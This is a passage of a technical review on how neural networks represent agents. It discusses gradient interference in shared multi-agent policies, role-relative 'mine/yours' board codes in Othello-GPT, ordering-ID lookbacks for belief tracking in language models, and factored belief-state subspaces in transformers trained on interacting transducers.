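In the Specialisation Game, agents who choose the same action split a reward of 1. The average reward is therefore the number of different actions chosen, divided by the number of agents. When 16 agents shared one policy with agent labels, they used only about two different actions on average, compared with about ten when they had separate networks.

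Sixteen agents choosing at random would earn 1 − (15/16)¹⁶ = 0.64 on average, and the separate networks did no better. Their advantage with 16 agents may therefore come from different random starting weights rather than learned specialisation. With two agents, they clearly learned something, since random choice would earn 0.75 on average.

To see why a shared network might struggle, suppose that A and B have the same observation o, and that a unit should become more active for A and less active for B. Their gradients, the changes to the weights that would most improve each agent's reward, pull in opposite directions:

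| Weights | Change from A | Change from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the observation | +δo | −δo | 0 |
| On A's label | +δ | 0 | +δ |
| On B's label | 0 | −δ | −δ |

In this ideal case the label weights can still learn the difference, but they are a small part of the network. Going by the published parameter counts, with 16 agents, 16,384 of the 18,512 parameters connect the observation to the hidden layer, and only 1,024 connect the label. Real gradients are also noisy, so they rarely cancel exactly, and an update that helps one agent can disturb another.

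Tessera and colleagues measured the conflict with the cosine similarity between agents' gradients, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The similarity was negative in the labelled network. When the researchers removed the observation and left only the label, the similarity was close to zero and the agents received more reward at every team size. They conclude that feeding observations and labels into the same network makes the interference worse.

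This test favours the network without observations, because an agent in the Specialisation Game can stick to its own action without looking at anything. Some of the drop in conflict is also automatic, since each agent has its own label weights, and these make up a much larger share of the smaller network.

Agents can interfere with each other even if they don't need different roles. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes a loss of cooperation to conflicting training signals from agents at different stages of learning. *GradPS* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that conflicting gradients can cancel out the updates to some units entirely. Its method copies each such unit several times and assigns each copy to a group of agents with more compatible gradients.

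### Generating a separate policy from each label

HyperMARL, the method that Tessera and colleagues propose, keeps observations and labels apart with a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. The hypernetwork receives only a label, or a learned list of numbers called an embedding, for each agent. The policy it generates receives only the observation. Its first layer is

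h = ReLU(Wᵢ o + bᵢ)

The hypernetwork makes the weights on the observation depend on the agent, so a first-layer unit can respond to food for agent A and to its absence for agent B. Training first averages each agent's experience into a change to that agent's weights, then combines these changes to update the hypernetwork. This keeps the noise in individual observations separate from the agent's identity for longer.

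In a task called Dispersion, where four agents should each collect a different piece of food, HyperMARL matched separate networks. A labelled network did worse, even with twice as much training. A second test used a task from *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2021), which proposed sharing weights only among agents with similar abilities and goals. Each agent must find the landmark that matches its colour, but it cannot see its own colour. With 30 agents in three equal groups, the labelled network did nearly as well as the others, with an average total reward of −430, compared with −415 for separate networks and −398 for HyperMARL. With five equal groups, it did much worse, scoring −835, compared with −403 for separate networks and −418 for HyperMARL.

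Labelled networks with as many parameters as HyperMARL still did worse in Dispersion, so size alone does not explain its advantage. The advantage could come from giving each agent its own weights on the observation. To test this, the researchers fed the observation into the hypernetwork along with the embedding. The weights still varied by agent, but performance fell both in Dispersion and in a task where 17 agents jointly control a humanoid body. This supports the interference explanation, although the modified hypernetwork also had to generate new weights for every observation, which is harder.

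The result on Dispersion may depend on the set-up. In *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Büchi, Flageat and colleagues, 2026), completion rates on Dispersion collapsed for both HyperMARL and a shared network without labels. Büchi and colleagues object to tying behaviours to fixed identities at all. Their method instead assigns new behaviours when an event occurs, such as a door opening. It was the only method to solve a task in which agents had to take turns holding down pressure plates to let the others through a door. This task requires a role-relative code, because any agent may have to hold the plate.

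None of these results shows whether the hidden units in HyperMARL are shared. To measure how differently the agents behave, Tessera and colleagues gave every agent's policy the same observations and compared the resulting action probabilities, which is a label swap measured at the output. HyperMARL's agents differed about as much as agents with separate networks, but their hidden units could still be shared, because two agents can represent food in the same way and act on it differently.

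The embeddings started at right angles to each other, with a cosine distance of 1. After training, the average distance was 0.88 when four agents had the same goal and 1.01 when they had different goals, so the common goal brought the embeddings slightly closer together. But the embeddings are only inputs to the hypernetwork, which could turn very different embeddings into the same policy.

The effect of a label swap on the hidden units would also be harder to interpret than in an ordinary labelled network. Since each agent has its own weights, unit 5 in A's policy may represent the same feature as unit 9 in B's. A unit-by-unit comparison would then show a difference even if both policies contained the same features.

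### Shared directions with different strengths

Some newer methods let agents share directions but use them to different degrees. Kim, Oh and Kim (2026), in *Prism*, write the weights of a layer as

Wᵢ = P · diag(sᵢ) · Qᵀ

Q contains the directions that the layer reads from its input, P contains the directions in which it writes its output, and sᵢ lists how strongly agent i uses each pair. All agents share P and Q. They also share some of the strengths, while the rest depend on the agent and can be zero.

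The test used a simulated ant whose four agents control different joints but all receive the same observation. The agents' strengths were similar early in training and then diverged. The training objective explicitly rewarded differences, so this result does not show that the task alone caused the divergence. Removing that reward made performance substantially worse.

A related method, *HPS*, is based on an analysis of gradients in shared networks. Different agents' gradients mostly changed the direction of the weights in similar ways but changed their scale in conflicting ways. If the same holds for what the networks learn, a unit might rise from 0 to 4 for agent A when food is nearby, but only from 0 to 1 for agent B. A probe trained on A with a threshold of 2 would have the right direction for both agents but would never detect food for B.

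## Networks that identify agents by order: Othello players and characters in stories

A one-hot label directly identifies the agent a shared policy is acting for. Other networks have to infer the agent from the order of the input. In the board game Othello, the players take turns, so a move's position in the sequence shows who made it. Some large language models keep track of characters in a story by the order in which the story mentions them, even though the characters have names.

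### A network that receives only moves

Othello is played on a board of 64 squares with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with four discs in the centre, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line, and then flip the trapped discs to their own colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received the list of squares played so far and had to predict a legal next move. The input did not describe the board, the rules or the colour of any disc. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before. Memorised games cannot explain this, because a network trained on data that excluded all games starting with a particular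 one of the four possible first moves had an error rate of only 0.02%.

Black usually plays the odd-numbered moves and White the even-numbered ones. But a player who has no legal move must pass, and the input does not mark passes, as Garg (2026) points out in *How High Is 0.6?*. Garg found that Othello-GPT predicted a legal move in 99.94% of all positions and in 98.67% of positions after a pass. A network that only counted moves would predict for the wrong player after a pass, so Othello-GPT probably infers many passes from the state of the board. The evidence is weak, though, because late in a game many of the empty squares are legal moves anyway.

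### Why probes for black and white did poorly

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% for a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which have a hidden ReLU layer, misclassified as few as 1.7% in the trained network and at least 25.4% in the random one. The researchers concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

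Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear code in the same network by changing the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The accuracies at the best layer were:

| Type of probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
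| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Four numbers are enough to show why the labels matter so much. Suppose that the activation along some direction, m, is +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for a disc of the opponent:

| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| Black disc | +1 | −1 |
| White disc | −1 | +1 |

For a disc that stays black, m alternates between +1 and −1 as the turn passes between the players, but a linear probe has to give m the same weight throughout. If a positive weight means "black", the probe classifies discs of both colours correctly when Black is to move and incorrectly when White is. A negative weight has the opposite result. Over a whole game, m averages zero for discs of either colour, so training drives the weight towards zero, and the direction seems to carry no information about the discs.

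In the crossed design, if the feature f is the disc's colour and the agent g is the player to move, these four numbers give b = 0, F = 0, A = 0 and I = 1, so the code is a pure interaction. If the feature is ownership instead, the same numbers give F = 1 and no interaction. A large interaction can therefore mean that the experimenter has divided the cases by identity when the network divides them by role.

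A nonlinear probe can still recover the colour. Let g be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and suppose that the network encodes g along another direction. No weighted sum of m and g separates black discs from white ones in all four cases, but two ReLU units can do it:

ReLU(m + g) + ReLU(−m − g)

This is 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one, regardless of whose turn it is. The network would encode only ownership and turn, and the probe would compute the colour from them. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, suspects that the original nonlinear probes did something like this.

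The linear probe for colours reached 75% accuracy mainly because it could identify empty squares. After n moves, 4 + n squares hold discs, so about 47% of squares are empty on average across the 59 positions the network processes. A probe that identified every empty square and picked the colour of every disc at random would be right about 0.47 + 0.53/2 = 73.5% of the time.

Garg's comparison supports the same conclusion. A classifier that used only which squares each player had filled, and when, without accounting for flips, was right about 80% of the time. Garg's linear probe for black and white scored lower, at 74.5%, while a linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" reached 98.6%. Only the 98.6% result requires the network to have computed the flips.

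Nanda also tested the change of sign directly, by training one probe on Black's turns and another on White's. Each probe was highly accurate on its own player's turns, and worked fairly well on the other player's turns once its answers for the two colours were swapped, although less well in the corners of the board. The directions of the two probes were nearly the negatives of each other. Without the swap, an ordinary test of cross-agent transfer would have found accuracy far below chance on the discs. Such consistently reversed answers show that the two conditions share an axis, but an experimenter might have concluded from the low accuracy that the players had separate codes. Accuracy at chance would have fit that conclusion.

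The same pattern appears in single units. Nanda found a unit in layer 5 that became active on odd-numbered moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. In both cases, the unit responds to an opponent's disc on D1 and one of the mover's own on E2.

### From order to role

Transformers use attention heads to move information between positions in a sequence. Each head computes how strongly the current position should draw on each earlier one, then copies information accordingly. Nanda and colleagues found heads in Othello-GPT that draw only on one side's moves, either those of the player to move or those of the opponent. These heads alternate between odd- and even-numbered moves from one step to the next, which gives the network a simple way to tell from a move's place in the sequence whether the current player or the opponent made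 it.

The network may use roles because the rules are the same for both players. Exchanging all the colours on the board turns White's legal moves into Black's, so a network that encodes ownership can use the same weights to compute legal moves for either player. One could test this by training a network on a version of the game in which Black flips trapped discs and White removes them. The network would then need to represent the players' identities as well as whose turn it is.

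A role-relative code has the odd consequence that captured discs keep their value of m, while all the other discs change sign. When Black captures a white disc, the disc belongs to the opponent of the player to move both before and after the capture, because the turn passes to White. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also has directions that represent which discs the latest move flipped, which would help it tell the two groups apart.

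To find out whether the network uses the ownership code, both groups of researchers edited the activations and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until their nonlinear probe reported the altered board. Nanda and colleagues simply added a multiple of the probe's direction w at every layer:

x′ = x + αw

They report these average numbers of errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed:

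| Change to one square | No edit | Nonlinear edit | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Removing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues' method also worked on boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, reducing the errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have learned the moves for such boards from examples, so it must apply something like the rules to the encoded board.

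The network appears to combine the board code with simpler rules, such as one that favours any empty square surrounded by discs. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, correct moves increasingly often appeared in an earlier layer than the first fully correct board. Edits still worked in this half of the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit, which suggests that the network was still using the board code.

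### How general the ownership code is

Later experiments have found the same code in much smaller networks and in another game. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes for ownership work even in a single-layer transformer. Nanda mentions that another researcher, Haoxing Du, observed the same thing in networks that play Go.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on two versions of Othello at once. In the first variant, a move flips only the outermost two trapped discs. In the second, a move removes the trapped discs, and the starting position and the rule for legal moves also differ. Linear probes could read whether a disc was "mine" or "yours" in every game. The probes' directions for ordinary Othello and the first variant were nearly the same in most layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. For ordinary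 Othello and the second variant, the similarity was only about 0.67. But adding the directions from ordinary Othello changed the network's representation of the board in either variant nearly as well as adding the variant's own directions. Transfer can therefore be almost complete even when cosine similarity is moderate.

The researchers also scrambled the symbols for the squares but kept the rules the same. The directions for the two versions had a similarity of 0.03, which a single rotation of the space raised to 0.98. The same procedure gave 0.68 for random directions. Like canonical correlation analysis in the monkey studies, this alignment finds codes with the same internal geometry even if no single probe could decode both.

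The code also has a common form across the board. An ordinary set of linear probes needs three directions for each of the 64 squares, 192 in all. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, replaced them with a probe that has one list of numbers for each square and one for each possible content (current player, opponent or empty):

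score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f꜀

rₛ describes the square, f꜀ describes its content, and B is a matrix that the probe computes from the network's activations. The score is highest for the content that the network assigns to that square. Two numbers for each type of content were enough for 99% accuracy. One axis separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separates the current player's discs from the opponent's. The probe needs 57.5% as many parameters as the ordinary probes. Edits based on this probe left almost no errors, although the researchers tried many edit strengths for each test position, which makes success easier. The network thus seems to build "my disc on D1" from a code for the role and a code for the place, rather than learn each combination separately.

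It is less clear why a network builds such a board. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes a "myopic" version of the network, whose training does not reward computations at one move for helping to predict later moves. This version represented the board much less well than a normal network did. This suggests that a normal network develops part of its representation of the board because it helps predict later moves. However, the myopic network was also harder to train and worse at the game, which could also explain the difference.

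### Tags for the order of mention

Players in Othello exchange roles at every move, while a character keeps the same place in the order throughout a story but may have a different place in another story. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) tests a language model on short stories. In one example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see inside the other's container. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if the character has no way of knowing.

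The dataset, CausalToM, combines 103 names, 21 objects and 23 contents, which the researchers call states. Some stories add a statement about whether each character can observe the other. Most of the 15 models tested were unreliable, and the researchers analysed three that scored above 80% with and without such statements:

| Model | No statement about observing | With a statement |
|---|---|---|
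| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96% | 91% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88% | 97% |

According to Prakash and colleagues, the models solve the task with tags that they call ordering IDs. A tag marks a character, an object or a state as the first or second of its kind in the story. Bob, the bottle and "beer" get first tags, while Carla, the cup and "coffee" get second tags. The model then proceeds as follows:

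1. It copies the tags of the character and the object to the word for the state, so the activations at "coffee" also contain the second character tag and the second object tag.
2. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their tags to the last position of the prompt, where it must produce the answer.
3. An attention head at that position finds the state whose character and object tags match, and retrieves its state tag, "second".
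4. Another head uses this state tag to find the word itself, "coffee", and copies it to the last position as the answer.

The researchers call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. In each of them, the model has put one copy of a tag next to the information it may need and another copy at the place where it will need it. Attention brings the two together. If q is a list of numbers computed at the last position and k is one computed at an earlier word, the weight that the head gives to that word is proportional to

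exp(q·k / √d)

where d is the length of the lists. Suppose, for illustration, that each matching tag adds 3 to the exponent. For a question about Carla and the cup, "beer" has no matching tags and "coffee" has two. Their weights are in the ratio of e⁰ to e⁶, or 1 to 403, so the head takes almost all its information from "coffee". For a question about Carla and the bottle, each state has one matching tag and the head would divide its attention equally. Matching alone could not produce the correct answer, "unknown".

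### How patching revealed the tags

The most telling experiment patches the last position of the prompt. In the story of Bob and Carla, the answer to a question about Carla's cup is "coffee". In a second story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer to the same question is "tea". The researchers copied the activations at the last position from the second story into the run on the first.

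In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, copying activations from after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases, because the model has already retrieved the word by then. Copying them from layers 34 to 52 consistently changed the answer to "beer", which is not the right answer to either story. The activations at these layers must therefore contain something like "the first state", which is tea in the second story and beer in the first, instead of a particular drink or a particular person's drink.

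Further experiments traced the earlier steps. In one, the second story had the same two sentences in reverse order, and the researchers swapped the activations at the words for the states. Each word stayed the same but received the tags of the other position. The model then answered with the other drink, and the effect was strongest at layers 33 to 38.

Another experiment swapped the tags at the characters and the objects. The swap alone should not change the answer, because the new tags would spread to both the states and the question and still match. The researchers therefore held the activations at the states fixed, so that only the question received the new tags. Swapping the tags at layers 20 to 34 changed the answer to the other drink, but only when the states were held fixed. The model's answer depends on whether two tags match, not on which tag a character has.

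The model appears to use a third lookback for statements such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". It creates a tag for the statement and uses it to retrieve information about the observed character when it processes the question. The researchers patched activations from a story in which one character can observe the other into a story in which the character cannot, and checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. Patching only the statement changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and patching only the question and answer changed it after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when both were patched together. This is consistent with each containing one of two matching tags, because replacing only one would break the match. The retrieved information seems to be the observed character's ordering tag, but Prakash and colleagues could not establish this with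 only two characters.

### What the characters share

The network uses the same procedure to retrieve answers about Bob and Carla but gives them different tags. The tags depend on the order in which the characters appear, so Carla has the second tag in one story and the first in another, just as Black's discs are "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. A probe that used the second tag to find Carla's drink would report Bob's drink in a story that began with Carla.

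Because the stories have only two characters, "second" is the same as "last", so the model might be assigning the tags by counting from either end of the story. Adding a third character would show which. It is also unclear how much the mechanism has to do with beliefs. Each container in the example is filled only once, so a character either knows what is inside or does not, and never has a false belief. A model could answer many of the questions by looking up who filled what. However, Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism generalises to BigToM, an existing dataset with more varied stories.

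### Probes for a character's belief and for the truth

When a character holds a false belief, researchers can test whether a model represents that belief separately from the truth. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used separate linear probes for what the character believes and what is true. According to a summary by Prakash and colleagues, simple probes could decode the beliefs of different agents, and changing the activations that carried those beliefs substantially changed how well the model reasoned about beliefs.

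*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to models that process video and text. Its dataset, GridToM, has 1,296 pairs of videos and descriptions in which two agents move between three rooms. A closed door can prevent the protagonist from seeing what the other agent does. For each attention head, the researchers trained one probe on whether a stated belief was correct from the protagonist's point of view and another on whether it was correct from that of an all-seeing observer.

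The two labels can differ only if the protagonist has missed something. In stories where the protagonist has seen everything, a probe trained on one label could also predict the other. Using both kinds of story gives all four combinations of labels, as in a crossed design. In the most sensitive heads of the model LLaVA-Next-Video, the four combinations formed separate clusters, and probes were accurate on many heads from the middle layers onwards. Shifting the activations of the best heads along the probes' directions also improved the model's answers. But the researchers used only 148 samples for training and validation, 37 of them for validation. When a model has hundreds of heads, a few may score well on so few samples by luck.

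*Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (Bortoletto et al., 2024) found that the accuracy of such probes depended on how the prompt was worded, even when the change should have made the task easier. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose that a representation of belief should be accurate and coherent, work uniformly across topics, and influence what the model does. The editing experiments address only the last requirement.

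Garg's reanalysis of the truth probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023 shows how a probe can fail the test of uniformity. In a model with 13 billion parameters, a probe trained on statements that one number is larger than another correctly classified only 7% of statements that one number is smaller. In a model with 70 billion parameters, the figure was 55%. Because 7% is far below chance, the smaller model's probe had learned a direction that reverses when "larger" becomes "smaller". That direction may have encoded which number was larger rather than whether the statement was true. As in Othello, the sign of the code depended on something the probe's labels left out.

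The wording of a text can also be enough to predict the answer without using the model's representations. Garg examined published probes that predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy. Classifiers that used only words and word fragments from the conversations reached 92% to 98%. Stories about beliefs carry the same risk, because a phrase such as "cannot observe" may predict what a character knows. A probe for beliefs should therefore outperform a classifier trained on the text alone, including on stories that use new wording and mention the characters in a different order.

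## Transformers trained on interacting agents: one subspace for each agent's state

Researchers who generate sequences from simple agents with known rules can calculate exactly what an ideal observer would infer at each step, which they cannot do when they study how a language model keeps track of characters, as Prakash and colleagues did. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences in which artificial agents respond to each other. The activations encoded what an ideal observer would infer about each agent, and the researchers could change the inference about one agent without changing the inference about the other.

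### Transducers and belief states

Ehrlich and colleagues model each agent as a transducer, an automaton that receives an input, produces an output and updates a hidden memory. Chance can affect both the output and the new memory. If agent T has memory r and receives input x, its rule gives the probability that it outputs y and moves to memory r′:

T(y, r′ | x, r)

One of the agents uses a process called mess3, which has three memory states and three output symbols. At each step, the agent stays in its state or moves to one of the other two, then outputs a symbol that usually matches its new state. Both probabilities depend on the input. For one input, the agent stays in its state 90% of the time and outputs the matching symbol 85% of the time. For the other, the figures are 70% and 60%.

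An observer sees the inputs and outputs but not the memory. The observer's probabilities for the memory states are called the belief state, η. After each step, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

η′(r′) = Σᵣ η(r) · T(y, r′ | x, r) / p(y | x)

The sum runs over the old memory states, and dividing by p(y | x), the probability of the output under the old belief, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

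Suppose the observer starts with a probability of one third for each state and then sees the symbol for state 0. The belief becomes 85%, 7.5% and 7.5% with the first input, but only 60%, 20% and 20% with the second. If the observer had the first input and next sees the symbol for state 1, again with the first input, the belief becomes 36%, 59% and 5%.

The belief state contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that a transformer trained on mess3 encodes the belief state linearly in its residual stream, the list of activations that each layer reads and adds to. The possible beliefs about mess3 form a fractal pattern inside a triangle, and linear regression recovered this pattern from the activations. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports linearly readable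 beliefs about a hidden variable with eight states in a model trained on more realistic text. Both experiments involved a single hidden process.

### Why the observer does not need a joint table

In a feedback loop of two agents, T receives x and outputs y, then U receives y and outputs the next x. The transformer receives each pair (x, y) as one token and has to predict the next pair. At that point, U has already produced the next x, but the transformer has not received it. The belief about U therefore has to cover both U's memory s and this pending output.

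A joint table would list a probability for every combination of r, s and x. The last entry follows from the others because they add up to 1, so the number of dimensions is

joint dimension = |R| · |S| · |X| − 1

where |R| and |S| are the numbers of memory states of T and U, and |X| is the number of symbols U can output. But if the beliefs about the two agents are independent, every entry is a product:

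η(r, s, x) = η_T(r) · η_U(s, x)

The observer can then keep two short lists side by side and multiply when necessary:

factored dimension = (|R| − 1) + (|S| · |X| − 1)

If each agent has three memory states and U has two output symbols, the table has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 entries and 17 dimensions. The two lists have 3 and 6 entries, so they need only 2 + 5 = 7 dimensions. The loops that Ehrlich and colleagues built give other totals. Their fractal2 process has two memory states and two symbols.

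| Loop | \|R\| | \|S\| | \|X\| | Joint dimension | Factored dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 3 | 3 | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| mess3 as T, fractal2 as U | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 5 |
| fractal2 as T, mess3 as U | 2 | 3 | 3 | 17 | 9 |
| mess3 as both | 3 | 3 | 3 | 26 | 10 |

The beliefs can be independent even though the agents constantly influence each other, because the observer sees every message. T's new memory depends only on its old memory and on x and y, so an observer who knows the messages would learn nothing more about T's memory by also learning U's. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that if the two beliefs start out independent, every update keeps them independent.

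Accurate linear probes for each agent do not show whether the network uses a joint table or separate lists. The probability that T is in state 0 is the sum of the joint table's entries with r = 0, and a linear probe can compute that sum. To tell the two formats apart, researchers have to count the dimensions that the activations occupy, or change one belief and examine the effect.

### Processes that do not interact

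Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, counted the dimensions of joint and separate representations of five independent processes. Three were mess3 processes, and two were "Bloch walks", for which the observer's knowledge is a point in a disc. Each token was a number standing for a combination of five symbols, one from each process, and the numbering did not reveal the combination. A joint representation varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate ones vary in a total of 5 × 2 = 10.

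After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, whereas the joint form would have needed about 135. The networks tended toward the separate form even when their residual stream had 480 dimensions, more than enough for the joint one.

To find the subspace for each process, Shai and colleagues varied its symbols while holding the other four sequences fixed, and took the main directions in which the activations changed. They measured how much two subspaces have in common with

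overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θ_d) / d

where d is the dimension of the smaller subspace and the θs are the angles between the two. The overlap is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. During training, it fell markedly for all ten pairs of processes, though only in the two main directions of each subspace. The five subspaces needed 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when counted together, so they still shared a little.

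These measurements come from the last layer, where the form of the output may contribute to the result. A transformer gives each token a score, and adding scores corresponds to multiplying probabilities. Here a token's probability is the product of five symbol probabilities, so its score can be a sum of five terms, one per process. A network could therefore track the processes jointly in its middle layers and still end with a few dimensions for each. But after training, the input token embeddings also used only about 12 important dimensions, and these sorted the tokens by their hidden symbols.

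In another experiment, Shai and colleagues replaced some of the tokens with random ones. An observer who doesn't know which tokens are genuine can no longer keep the five beliefs independent, so storing them separately loses information. At every noise level, the networks still reached about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. When the noise was high, they expanded to more dimensions, but only later in training. The researchers interpret this as a built-in preference for separate representations. It could also be that separate beliefs provide most of the achievable improvement in prediction and training finds the largest improvements first.

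Recurrent networks, the kind Redman and Fang used, had a weaker preference. A simple recurrent network with 32 units needed about 10 dimensions, and one with 64 units needed about 16.

The separate form also appeared when the processes formed a chain, where each one's rules depend on the symbols of those before it and influence runs in only one direction. In *From monoliths to modules* (2025), Boyd, Nowak and colleagues worked out how to split a large transducer into smaller ones in networks of this kind. Ehrlich and colleagues extended the question to agents that influence each other in both directions.

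### Reading and changing the belief about one agent

The main experiment used mess3 as T and fractal2 as U. Each sequence had eight pairs of symbols, and the transformer had four layers and a 120-dimensional residual stream. After 50,000 training steps, linear probes on the last layer reconstructed the beliefs about both agents on new sequences with an R² (the share of variance explained) of at least 0.992.

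Part of this accuracy does not depend on training. In the loop with the roles swapped, R² was at least 0.83 even in a network with random weights, because such a network still passes on information about recent tokens, which largely determine the belief. Training raised R² to at least 0.998. Probes for beliefs taken from shuffled sequences explained almost none of the variance at any stage.

To test whether the network uses the beliefs, Ehrlich and colleagues patched them one agent at a time. They first described the activations h as a function of the two beliefs:

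h ≈ c + E_T η_T + E_U η_U

E_T and E_U are matrices that they fitted to the data, and c is a constant. They then took the belief about T at the same position in another sequence, η_T′, and edited the activations:

h′ = h + E_T (η_T′ − η_T)

The target was the prediction of an ideal observer with the new belief about T and the old one about U. The researchers measured distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions, and calculated how much of the gap the edit closed:

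closed gap = 1 − KL(edited, target) / KL(unedited, target)

The edits closed about 98% of the gap. This figure excludes the roughly one quarter of cases in which the old and new predictions were too similar to distinguish. Many of the combined beliefs could not occur in any real sequence, so the network cannot have memorised the right predictions for them. Edits that moved the belief only part of the way produced the appropriate intermediate predictions.

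This result is evidence against a joint table. In a table, a new belief about T changes the entries by (η_T′ − η_T) · η_U, which depends on the belief about U, whereas these edits did not depend on it. But the researchers again worked at the last layer. The probability of the next pair is p(x) · p(y | x), where U's belief determines the first factor and T's the second, so the two agents' scores add up at the last layer even if earlier layers combine the beliefs differently. Probes on those earlier layers show that the first two produce nearly all of the structure, but the published edits do not test how the network uses it there.

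Editing the last position after the last layer also leaves only the final step from activations to scores, so it cannot show whether the network would use the new belief to process another pair. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) distinguishes the belief state from the next-token probabilities, which are weighted sums of its entries. Two belief states can give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones. In the main loop, the belief about U has three dimensions, but only the probability of the pending x affects the next prediction, and that is a single number because x has two possible values. The edits to U's belief tested only this number. Editing an earlier layer and then continuing the sequence for several pairs would test the other two dimensions.

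### How separate the subspaces are

Different agents' subspaces overlapped more when defined by the directions along which the beliefs change the activations than when defined by the directions that probes read. The probes' subspaces overlapped by 0.05 on average, while those given by E_T, E_U and their equivalents in other loops overlapped by 0.13 to 0.58. Random subspaces of the same size would overlap by less than 0.07 in the two-agent loops.

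A probe can use any direction that follows one agent's belief and ignores the other's, including a weak copy of that belief that hardly affects the output. Ehrlich and colleagues suspect that some of their probes did this, and they found it crucial to base the edits on E_T and E_U instead. The larger overlaps are therefore more relevant to how the network uses the beliefs. One can read and change each belief separately, although their subspaces are not fully orthogonal. In most loops, removing the overlapping part of an edit made little difference to its success.

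Edits worked much less well in loops with the simple nonunifilar source (sns), a process that has two memory states. One of its two symbols appears only when it returns from the second state to the first.

| Loop | Belief edited | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| mess3 as T, sns as U | mess3 | 74% |
| mess3 as T, sns as U | sns | 90% |
| sns as T, mess3 as U | sns | 69% |
| sns as T, mess3 as U | mess3 | −41% |

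The negative value means the edit moved the prediction further from the target. The edit had disturbed the encoding of sns, and removing the overlapping part raised the result to 14%. Every other loop reached at least 96%. The amount of overlap does not explain the difference, since some loops with similar overlap worked well.

Ehrlich and colleagues leave the cause to future research. One possibility is that sns makes some predictions certain. After the symbol for a return, the observer knows that the process is in its first state and cannot immediately produce that symbol again. The score for an impossible symbol has to be extremely low, so a small change in belief near certainty requires a large change in score. An edit proportional to the change in belief would be too small, and a small side effect of editing the partner could make the predictions much worse.

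### More agents and unseen messages

Representing each agent's belief separately takes fewer dimensions than representing them jointly, and the savings grow quickly with the number of agents. Ehrlich and colleagues arranged two to five mess3 agents in a ring, with each agent's output becoming the next one's input. Each agent has nine combinations of memory and pending output, so representing beliefs about N agents takes 8N dimensions separately and 9^N − 1 jointly. For five agents, that is 40 dimensions compared with 59,048.

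These are upper limits, and the beliefs vary mostly along fewer dimensions. To capture 95% of their variance, the joint form would need 19 dimensions for three agents, 52 for four and 124 for five. The trained networks used within one dimension of the number needed for separate beliefs, which is 2.5 to 11 times smaller. A residual stream of 120 dimensions is too small for the full joint form with three or more agents, so lack of space might have forced the separation. The wide networks of Shai and colleagues make this less likely, because they had room for the joint form but did not use it.

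Separate beliefs are sufficient only for an observer who sees all the messages. Suppose a message either puts both agents on alert or leaves both calm, with equal probability. An observer who misses it should give each agent a 50% chance of being on alert, but should also know that both are in the same state. Multiplying the separate beliefs would give a 25% chance that only T is on alert, even though that can't happen.

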